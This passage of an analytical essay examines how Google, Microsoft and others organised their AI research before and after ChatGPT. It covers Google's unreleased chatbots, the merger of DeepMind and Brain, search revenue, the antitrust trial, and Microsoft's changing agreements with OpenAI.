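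This is the best evidence for Page's claim that work on search would lead step by step towards general AI, although another organisation took the next step. In June 2018 OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk, Sutskever and others had founded in 2015, used the Transformer design for its first GPT model, which learned to predict text and could then be adapted to several tasks. Google released its own Transformer model, BERT, four months later. By October 2019 it was using BERT to interpret one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

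So Google kept some of the value in its main business, where Arora and colleagues would expect, and publication gave the rest to others. Google obtained a US patent on the design in 2019 but did not use it to stop competitors. In 2017 the design looked like a better method of translation, and keeping it secret might have driven away researchers who wanted to publish. Seven of the paper's eight authors had left Google by the end of 2022 anyway, most to start companies or join young ones.

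The LessWrong *Book review* reports that DeepMind underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, and that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Goertzel had feared that Google's programmers would neglect the science of the mind, but DeepMind, which Google had bought to get its scientists, made the opposite mistake and looked down on engineering.

### The chatbots Google kept back

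Nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had a chatbot that could discuss almost any subject. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a Transformer-based model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on public social media conversations. Human judges rated whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation, unlike vague answers such as "I don't know". The full version averaged 79% on these two measures, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested.

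The paper also reported that people gave better ratings to versions of Meena with a lower loss, and that the correlation was very close. A manager could therefore have expected a larger model to hold a better conversation. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in the same month as the Meena paper. Google did build a larger model, LaMDA, which it announced in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena.

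Google did not release Meena or LaMDA to the public. It said in 2020 that it was still weighing the risks and benefits of releasing Meena, citing safety and bias. The concern was reasonable, since users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. LaMDA also made false statements that sounded confident, which is a bigger problem for a company whose users trust it to find correct information than for other companies. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. That August it let a small number of people try a demonstration of LaMDA that was limited to a few set activities.

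Daniel De Freitas, who led the work on Meena, and Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, pressed Google to offer the chatbot to the public and add it to the company's voice assistant. They left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Shazeer later said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who had worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Google struggled to balance risk against wanting to stay ahead in the field.

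These accounts agree, but Shazeer and De Freitas were promoting a start-up whose main advantage was that it could launch what Google would not. They also knew only the reasons that executives gave them. An executive who worried that direct answers would reduce the number of searches with advertisements might have found it easier to talk about safety. The replacement effect would cause the same delay as concern for Google's reputation, and each answer from a large model also cost more to produce than a page of search results. No public evidence from before ChatGPT distinguishes between these motives. They probably reinforced one another, since Google was not yet losing business to a competitor by waiting.

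### Did Google buy or build?

Goertzel predicted that Google would buy an AGI rather than build one. Google had no AGI in 2022, so its history can test only his reasons for the prediction. DeepMind fits his view of Google's culture very well. It was the only lasting group at Google with AGI as its declared goal, and Google bought it already formed. Its founders spent years trying to keep it separate from the rest of the company.

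The purchase of DNNresearch also supports Goertzel, but less strongly, because Google already had a neural network group for the three researchers to join. That group had started with an employee who was the sort of engineer Goertzel thought Google had too many of.

Google Brain is the main evidence against the prediction. Google's staff built it up from a part-time project, and the Transformer, BERT, Meena and LaMDA all came from Brain or from teams that worked closely with it. Google did not need to set up an AGI group to produce any of them. If general AI does grow out of language models, Google will have developed the most important part in-house while also funding DeepMind to pursue AGI through games.

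What Google had bought had also become hard to separate from what it had built. Hinton and Sutskever worked inside Brain, where Sutskever helped invent a translation method in 2014 that the Transformer later improved on. AlphaGo ran on chips that Google had designed for its own neural networks. DeepMind had sold itself to get that kind of computing power, and without a buyer it might have remained a small company with a program that played Atari games very well.

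## What changed at Google after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It answered in plain sentences the kind of question people had been typing into Google. Google had no comparable product because it had let only a small number of people try LaMDA. Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, and that some people feared a change in technology that could upend the company's business.

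Accounts differ on who raised the alarm. Deccan Herald credits the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red", though he didn't deny that someone had, according to Fortune (2023). He asked Page and Brin, who had given up their executive jobs in 2019, to help with the company's AI plans. They approved some of the plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. By Goertzel's account, Looks's AGI team had lacked such support ten years earlier. Now search seemed to be in danger, which gave every senior manager a reason to care.

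In February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. An advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Executives had held LaMDA back for fear of this kind of embarrassment, but Google opened Bard to the public the next month. In May 2024 Google's new AI search summaries showed some users advice to put glue on pizza. Google fixed the worst errors but kept the feature.

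The models still made things up, as LaMDA had, but Google now had more to lose by waiting. This doesn't show whether Google had been protecting its reputation or its advertising revenue before ChatGPT, because competition makes waiting riskier in either case.

In March 2023 Google's staff learned that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The contract was worth about $3 billion a year, less than 2% of Google's search revenue. But Microsoft had just added OpenAI's technology to Bing, which few people had taken seriously until then, and other phone makers might have followed Samsung. In the end Samsung stayed with Google.

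### One AI group instead of two

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, two years after refusing to give DeepMind more independence. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. Justifying the merger to his staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that AI, "and ultimately AGI", could bring about one of the greatest transformations in history, and that the new unit had to work faster and make decisions more simply. He also promised close collaboration with Google's product divisions and added a vice president of product to his leadership team. *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (Daily Research News, 2023) reports that Jeff Dean became chief scientist and James Manyika took charge of what remained of Google Research.

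There was also a practical case for merging Brain and DeepMind, which had each been training large language models with separate teams that needed the same scarce chips. The combined group released its first Gemini models in December 2023.

In October 2024 Pichai also moved the team behind the Gemini chatbot, Bard's successor, into Google DeepMind. He told employees that this would improve "feedback loops" and get new models into the app sooner. Techyes (2024) compared this to Meta putting its AI research group inside a product division. The move also brought the laboratory closer to Google's hybrid model of research, which DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to avoid.

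Judged by the four tests for a dedicated AGI group, Google DeepMind still has the stated goal and its own staff, and its budget may be safer than before. Since 2023 Alphabet has reported the cost of developing its general AI models at the parent-company level, separately from search and cloud computing, which suggests that the head of a product division can't cut it to make up for a bad quarter. The group also still does research with no obvious link to search, such as predicting protein structures, but Google does not publish how many of the group's researchers work on long-term questions and how many on the next release.

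Google's AI researchers are now less protected from product deadlines. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led research in the merged group from the start, is now both a senior vice president of Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, so he is responsible for both the research and its use across the company. The group has also become more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the group was waiting six months to publish papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. The delay is clearly meant to make it harder for competitors to build on Google's research, as OpenAI did with the Transformer, but it may also drive away researchers who want to publish.

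Google had already owned an AGI group for almost nine years when ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT did not cause it to start one. Instead, ChatGPT led Google to make that group central to the company. The group gained computers and influence, and lost most of its separation from product work.

### What an AI answer costs

One early objection to a Google chatbot was its cost. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, though he expected the difference to shrink quickly. Morgan Stanley estimated that Google had handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. By Hennessy's estimate, an AI answer would have cost about 2 cents, and answering every search that way would have added about $59 billion a year to Google's costs, when Alphabet's entire operating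 profit was about $75 billion.

Morgan Stanley's own projection was much lower, at about $6 billion in extra costs if a model answered half of all searches in 50 words, or roughly 0.36 cents per answer. The average Google search brought in about 4.9 cents in 2022, more than an AI answer would have cost by either estimate. But most searches carry no advertisements, so an AI answer to a question about history, for example, would have added costs without bringing in revenue.

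Prices since then suggest that the cost was manageable. Google charges developers an introductory $2 per million tokens that its model Gemini 4 Carbon reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. At those prices, reading 2,000 tokens of search results would cost 0.4 cents, and writing a 50-word answer of about 70 tokens would cost 0.07 cents. Google plans to double these prices later, and a model that reasons at length before answering writes many more tokens. But Carbon is Google's strongest model, and a search summary can use a cheaper one.

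### Whether AI answers replaced search profits

*Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023) described Google's problem as competing with chatbots without destroying its advertising business. Google responded mainly by putting AI on the search page, next to the advertisements. A project called Magi became AI Overviews, which Google launched in 2024. For some searches, a language model puts a short summary of the results above them. AI Mode followed in 2025 and lets people ask longer questions and follow-up questions. The Gemini app remained a separate chatbot.

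The table gives Alphabet's revenue from "Google Search & other", which is mostly search advertising, and its capital spending, both in billions of dollars. The yearly figures come from Alphabet's own results. The 2026 figures come from Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) for search revenue and ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) for capital spending.

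| Period | Search revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162.5 | 9% | 31.5 |
| 2023 | 175.0 | 8% | 32.3 |
| 2024 | 198.1 | 13% | 52.5 |
| 2025 | 224.5 | 13% | 91.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 63.4 | 12% | 51.4 |

Google's search revenue rose by $62 billion, or 38%, between 2022 and 2025, so AI answers did not destroy the business in those three years. Revenue grew faster after Google introduced AI Overviews, although advertising revenue also depends on the economy and on how well Google matches advertisements to searches.

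Results for the third quarter of 2026 were less reassuring. Clicks on advertisements rose by 8%, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, and the price per click rose by 4%, according to figures from Alphabet's filing reported in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Together these account for the 12% growth in revenue, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12. Pichai said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). If searches are growing faster while clicks on advertisements are growing more slowly, people may be clicking on fewer advertisements per search, as one would expect if AI answers satisfied some of them. Alphabet did not give the number of searches, which is needed to check this.

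Independent studies show more clearly how AI summaries affect clicks on ordinary links. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google disputed the method. The summaries appear mostly for questions that a short text can answer, so people might have clicked less after those searches even without a summary.

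There is less evidence on advertisements. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that in its clients' results for informational searches with AI Overviews, the share of people who clicked on an advertisement after seeing it fell from about 20% in June 2024 to about 6% in September 2025. The data cover only one agency's clients, and Google does not make most of its money from informational searches. Google's chief business officer told investors in 2025 that searches with AI Overviews earned about as much as searches without them. Both could be true if people who want to buy something still click on advertisements.

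So far, publishers seem to have lost more from AI answers than Google has. Google earns nothing directly from clicks on ordinary links, so it can do without them for a while. But it would suffer later if publishers stopped producing the pages its models summarise.

### What Google's witnesses told an antitrust court

The most detailed evidence on how Google's managers saw AI comes from a lawsuit. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he decided on remedies in September 2025. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) notes that no witness at the first trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. That trial took place in autumn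 2023, less than a year after the code red. At the 2025 remedies hearing, the first witness presented that threat as a central issue.

Sissie Hsiao, who had run the Gemini app, testified that Google tracked how much chatbots were "cannibalizing" search, and that Gemini was not taking away a significant number of searches. People rarely used chatbots to shop, and shopping searches bring in much of the advertising money. Google wanted Gemini to send shopping questions back to search because the app carried no advertisements. But Hsiao also said that the app had failed if people had to search after using it. A manager with both aims would have had trouble deciding how good to make Gemini's shopping advice.

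Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Safari is only one browser, and Google's head of search said that American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews. If nothing else had changed, revenue per search could have fallen by almost 2% before Google lost money on the feature.

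Google was far behind OpenAI in chatbots. In March 2025, it estimated that people sent Gemini about 140 million queries a day and ChatGPT 1.2 billion. It had turned down OpenAI's request to use its search results in ChatGPT. It also agreed to pay Samsung to install Gemini on phones, with a share of advertising revenue that the app did not yet earn. These decisions suggest that Google was trying to pre-empt a rival and was willing to spend money on Gemini before it made a profit.

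Some of this testimony helped Google's case, because the company argued that AI was so competitive that the court should not restrain Google much. Its witnesses therefore had a reason to stress the competition. Google also argued that AI products lay outside the markets in the lawsuit, but Mehta disagreed and pointed to Google's decision to build AI into search.

The judge in *United States v. Google* concluded that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines and that no rival had taken market share from Google. As far as he knew, Bing had not gained any share by adding AI. The alarm over Samsung in 2023 therefore looks exaggerated. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies. Google kept its Chrome browser and can still pay to be the default search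 engine. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) dates the final judgment to December 2025 and gives its term as six years.

Mehta allowed the payments partly because AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search company had been in decades. In court, OpenAI's success helped Google keep a valuable part of its old business, even though it had frightened the company into changing its plans.

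### Alphabet's spending and its stake in Anthropic

Google first responded to ChatGPT by reorganising, and increased its spending later. Alphabet's capital spending hardly rose in 2023. The company plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, about six times the 2022 figure, and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*.

This money pays for data centres and chips, and most of it is not for AGI research. The same equipment also serves search, YouTube and companies that rent Google's computers. Cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the division's operating profit rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion. That rise in profit accounts for about four fifths of the growth in Alphabet's operating profit.

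Even Alphabet can't pay for all this out of its current income. In the third quarter, it spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, its second consecutive quarterly shortfall. It borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. Rijo found spending commitments of $1.08 trillion in Alphabet's filing, some lasting beyond 2031. The share price fell by about a tenth in evening trading after the results. Page and Brin's votes still protect the company from its other shareholders, but they don't lower its borrowing costs.

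Google has also invested in a competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells some of the same services as Google DeepMind. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025, from court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no votes or board seat. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since, so the share may have changed. The Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, then asked only for notice of new investments, but Mehta rejected that request.

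The stake is only a partial hedge for Google. If Anthropic took $10 billion a year of profit from Google, a 14% share of that profit would return $1.4 billion, but the stake would return nothing if OpenAI took the $10 billion instead. Google gains more directly by renting computers to Anthropic. In October 2025 the two companies announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that gives Anthropic access to up to one million of Google's AI chips. Some of what Anthropic earns from Google's competitors or customers therefore comes back to Google as rent.

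Alphabet's stakes in other companies have become large enough to distort its profits. It earned about $175 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of about $230 billion. Its operations could not have produced nearly that much, so much of the profit must have come from investment gains. In the third quarter it lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. CNBC attributed the loss to SpaceX and Anthropic, according to ABC Color, while TheWrap attributes it only to SpaceX.

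### Google's models in late 2026

Three years after Google's code red, OpenAI declared its own. Goldman (2025) reported in December that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared it in response to Google's Gemini 3 model and growing competition from Anthropic and Meta.

Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the public for years, but it now adds a new model to its search engine on the day of the model's general release. It made Gemini 4 Argon widely available in mid-October 2026 and announced its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Carbon is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Google first gave it to selected cybersecurity companies. On 10 November, Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*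 reports that consumers need Google's most expensive AI subscription and lists AI Mode in search among the places where Carbon is available.

Google has caught up with its rivals. At its launch, Carbon came first on an index of nine tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 59 points to 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* warns that such tests give only a partial picture when the leading models are a few points apart, and reports that Carbon ranked only fourth for building web pages. A one-point lead can also disappear within two weeks. On the day Google opened Carbon to the public, Anthropic released new models that it says lead on most tests.

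Pichai says the Gemini app has also grown to 1 billion users. This does not mean that it has overtaken ChatGPT, because companies count users differently, and a person who opens the app once may count as much as one who depends on it. Google can also promote Gemini on its own phones and web pages, so the number reflects distribution as much as the quality of the research.

### Google without ChatGPT

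The case that ChatGPT changed Google's plans is strongest for the first six months after its release, though nobody can observe what Google would have done otherwise. Google had kept a working chatbot unreleased for almost three years, then released it within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also merged two laboratories that it had kept separate for nine years. This timing is hard to explain as a coincidence, and it is what the economics of pre-emption would predict for a company whose profits were suddenly threatened.

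Google might have moved soon even without ChatGPT. It began letting people try LaMDA in August 2022, and in September DeepMind published a paper on its own chatbot, Sparrow. Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that he was considering a limited release of Sparrow that year, but ChatGPT was already out by then, so his remark doesn't show what he had planned before. Another company might also have shocked Google if OpenAI had waited. Character.AI, founded by former Google employees who had worked on Meena, opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022. It caused no code red at Google, perhaps because people used it for entertainment and not in place of search.

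Google's later spending is harder to attribute to ChatGPT. Scaling laws had already given Google a reason to train larger models, and cloud customers were soon asking to rent more computers than it had. But that demand is not an independent cause, since some of it came from businesses that wanted AI because of ChatGPT.

The same problem affects the revenue figures. Search revenue grew by 38% between 2022 and 2025. Without rival chatbots, it might have grown faster, because people would have had fewer alternatives to search, or more slowly, because Google would have had less reason to add AI to search. Internal plans from before November 2022, with launch dates for LaMDA and estimates of its effect on advertising, would be much better evidence than anything Google has said since.

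## Why did Microsoft, Amazon and Apple turn to outside AI developers?

Google owned two large AI laboratories when ChatGPT appeared, so it could respond with its own models. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple could have paid for similar laboratories, but they relied much more on other companies. Microsoft financed OpenAI, Amazon financed Anthropic, and Apple eventually turned to Google.

### Building, buying or renting

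A company that starts its own AI group controls the work and keeps what it learns, but it may need years to hire researchers, set up computers and work through failed experiments. Buying a laboratory saves time, as Google found with DeepMind, but few good laboratories are for sale, and a competition authority may object. The quickest choice is to pay an outside developer for the use of its models. This costs little at first, but the developer can later raise its price, sell the same model to competitors or end the arrangement.

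Suppose the supplier charges f for each answer, and the company's own model would cost c per answer to run. The company needs Q answers a year, and its own research group would cost F a year. Let h be the yearly chance that the supplier cuts the company off, and L the loss if it does. Building is then cheaper if

F < (f − c) × Q + h × L

If the supplier charges 1 cent per answer, the company's own model costs 0.4 cents per answer to run, and the research group costs $3 billion a year, the company needs 500 billion answers a year to justify building its own model. That is about 1.4 billion a day, slightly more than Google's estimate of ChatGPT's traffic in March 2025. If there is also a 10% chance each year of losing $10 billion because the supplier ends the arrangement, the threshold falls to about 333 billion answers a year. A second supplier of similar quality would make that loss much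 smaller, so competition among AI developers favours renting.

This calculation assumes the company's own group would succeed. If the group had only an even chance of producing a usable model, the company might have to pay for both the group and the supplier.

Since 2024, large companies have also hired a start-up's leaders and much of its staff without buying the start-up. They pay the start-up to license its technology, and much of the money goes to its investors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, along with most of the roughly 70 employees of his next company, Inflection AI. Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million, or more than $9 million for each person. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and rehired its co-founder Noam Shazeer.

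These deals are quick because they usually don't need a competition authority's approval in advance. Regulators can still examine them. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. Employees who stay behind can end up in a company without its founders or most of its researchers.

### Why Microsoft Research did not become an AGI group

Microsoft founded Microsoft Research in 1991, seven years before Google existed. The laboratory covered most of computer science, and its staff published freely. It was also good at deep learning. In 2015 four researchers at its Beijing laboratory won the image-recognition contest that Hinton's students had won three years earlier. Their error rate was 3.57%, less than a quarter of the students' rate. Their network had 152 layers and used connections that let information skip some of them, as the Transformer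 later did.

In July 2017 Microsoft set up Microsoft Research AI, which Fitzgerald and colleagues counted as an AGI project. It brought together about 100 researchers from separate branches of AI to work on more general systems, and journalists described it as a rival to DeepMind. Microsoft therefore had the researchers and an ambition close to building AGI, but it hadn't organised its computers and engineers around one large project.

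On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the co-founder Bill Gates in an email that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into the difference between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's. He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed to win games. He took them more seriously when they used the same computing systems for language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. The US government's antitrust case against Google later made the email public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*.

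Scott's main example was BERT, a Transformer model Google released in 2018. Microsoft knew the design but needed about six months to train the large, 340-million-parameter version because its computing systems weren't adequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months, so by his count it gained a year to put the model into products and build larger ones. Seven months after his email, Google described Meena, a model nearly eight times as large.

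Google had published its method, but Microsoft could not use it quickly without experience of similar work, which illustrates the idea of absorptive capacity. In the email *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott described very good machine-learning specialists in the search, vision and speech teams. But the core deep learning groups within those teams were very small, and their ambitions had been "constrained". More money would not have helped at once, because they still had to learn how to work at a larger scale. He estimated that Microsoft was several years behind.

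Scott's email may leave out Microsoft's strengths, because he was arguing for a deal with OpenAI and the public copy is heavily redacted. Nadella had apparently already made up his mind when he forwarded it the same day to the finance chief, Amy Hood, as an explanation of "why I want us to do this".

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk had failed to buy DeepMind the year before. In December 2015 they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to lead its research. OpenAI says the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations.

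That was far too little for the computing OpenAI wanted. In 2016 Microsoft sold it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. After an OpenAI program beat a professional player of the video game Dota 2 in 2017, Altman asked for computing worth about $300 million at list prices.

Microsoft's executives were doubtful. Nadella couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, though he thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams. Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI and research division, had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI about a year earlier. The head of the cloud business wanted at least $500 million in extra revenue to justify the cost. But Scott worried in January 2018 that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon" and criticise Microsoft on the way out. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher, feared that OpenAI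 would then share a big innovation with Microsoft's competitors.

The dates suggest that Google mattered more than Amazon in changing Microsoft's mind about OpenAI. Microsoft was already worried about Amazon in January 2018 but did not invest until July 2019, a month after Scott described the trouble with BERT. Nadella also testified in 2026 that Google had been Microsoft's main AI competitor since it bought DeepMind, according to People Matters. The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT*, which reports the emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, instead attributes the change to Amazon. Microsoft probably wanted to keep OpenAI as a customer partly because it feared Amazon, and was willing to depend on OpenAI's research partly because it feared Google.

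### What Microsoft gave up for OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. For the first billion it got a share of future profits and an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, according to Exame's *Nadella chama conselho que demitiu Altman de 'cidade de amadores' em julgamento* (2026).

Besides the money, Microsoft gave OpenAI scarce computers that its own AI teams then had to do without. Nadella testified that the decision was a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself. He also said Microsoft was in effect outsourcing much of its core technology and becoming massively dependent on OpenAI, so he wanted access to OpenAI's inventions and wanted Microsoft to keep learning as well.

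In April 2022, as he prepared to invest $10 billion more in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become Microsoft. In the early 1980s, IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system and let Microsoft sell the software to other manufacturers. Microsoft then became the more powerful company in the personal computer market.

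GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI. Nadella replied in court that the return could just as easily have been zero. He had a reason to stress the risk, since he was defending Microsoft against Musk's claims, but OpenAI did have very little to sell in 2019.

Microsoft also agreed not to pursue AGI itself. The contract limited how much computing Microsoft could use to train a model, as Fortune (2025) reported when the restriction ended. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The restriction is a legal reason why Microsoft had no AGI group in the last years before the 2025 agreement, whatever its managers thought of the research. It doesn't explain why Microsoft had no such group before 2019, when the main obstacles seem to have been small teams and inadequate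 computing systems.

Another term, the "AGI clause", would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created an AGI. The clause depended on what counted as AGI, as did the promise DeepMind's founders had obtained from Google. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *The Information* reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a separate financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could earn its earliest investors about $100 billion in profit.

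Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would use a very good but ordinary model as an excuse to end or change the agreement. This raised both h and L in the earlier formula. Microsoft could have lost its supplier just as OpenAI's technology became most valuable, and it had promised not to develop a substitute.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

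OpenAI needed Microsoft's support in 2025 to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In the agreement of 28 October, Microsoft gave its support and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. An independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed the claim.

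Some restrictions remained. Microsoft (2025) said that if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, its models would have to stay below certain computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI. These limits were much higher than the computing used for the leading models of the time. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

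Six months later the companies changed the agreement again because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that Microsoft thought this might breach its contract. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company, though its products must normally appear on Microsoft's cloud first. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can have one too. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

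The revised deal between Microsoft and OpenAI no longer included the AGI clause. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of what it earns from its products, reportedly up to a total of $38 billion, so the payments would stop after OpenAI had earned $190 billion.

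OpenAI also said it would gradually stop giving Microsoft its frontier research, except what Microsoft needs to sell the products. Microsoft can therefore keep using OpenAI's models while learning less about how OpenAI makes them. A company in this position has a stronger reason to do its own research, even if the models are free.

### Microsoft's superintelligence team

Microsoft announced its own group, the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, on 6 November 2025, nine days after the first of these agreements. Suleyman led it, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AGI as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. The team's stated purpose is to build a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control. The quick announcement suggests that the contract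 had delayed Microsoft.

Microsoft had already trained some large models within the old limits. MAI-1-preview, introduced in August 2025, used 15,000 Nvidia chips but fell short of competing models. In March 2026 Nadella reorganised the company's AI work and moved Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, out of Suleyman's control so that Suleyman could concentrate on models. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* calls this a striking change from Nadella's earlier view that AI models would become commodities. It also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly want to control how people work inside other companies' software, which would make them Microsoft's competitors as well as its suppliers.

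By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, was leading the superintelligence team. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

The team's models improved quickly, at least on Microsoft's own tests. In June, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Seven In-House AI Models At Build 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained the model without copying the outputs of other laboratories' models, and that it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test.

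In October Microsoft finished the first stage of training MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. This stage used 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. Assuming a price of $4 per chip-hour, it cost about $58 million, less than half a percent of Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Salaries, failed experiments and later training would add a great deal to that. Still, a company that already has the researchers and data centres can train a large model at a modest additional cost.

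Suleyman told employees that the new model was stronger than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing to train. The claim, reported in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, rests on private tests of how well the models predict patterns in information. A base model still needs much more training before customers can use it, and OpenAI already had a newer model. Microsoft also had years of access to OpenAI's research methods, so some of its efficiency may come from what it learned as a partner.

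The superintelligence team meets two of the four tests for a dedicated AGI group, since it has a stated goal and its own staff. Microsoft has not published the team's budget. The team seems poorly protected from product work, because Nadella expects it to reduce the cost of Microsoft's products and meet business customers' needs as well as make research breakthroughs. Its models already run in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. In November 2026 the company released seven more, including models for programming, cybersecurity and images, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

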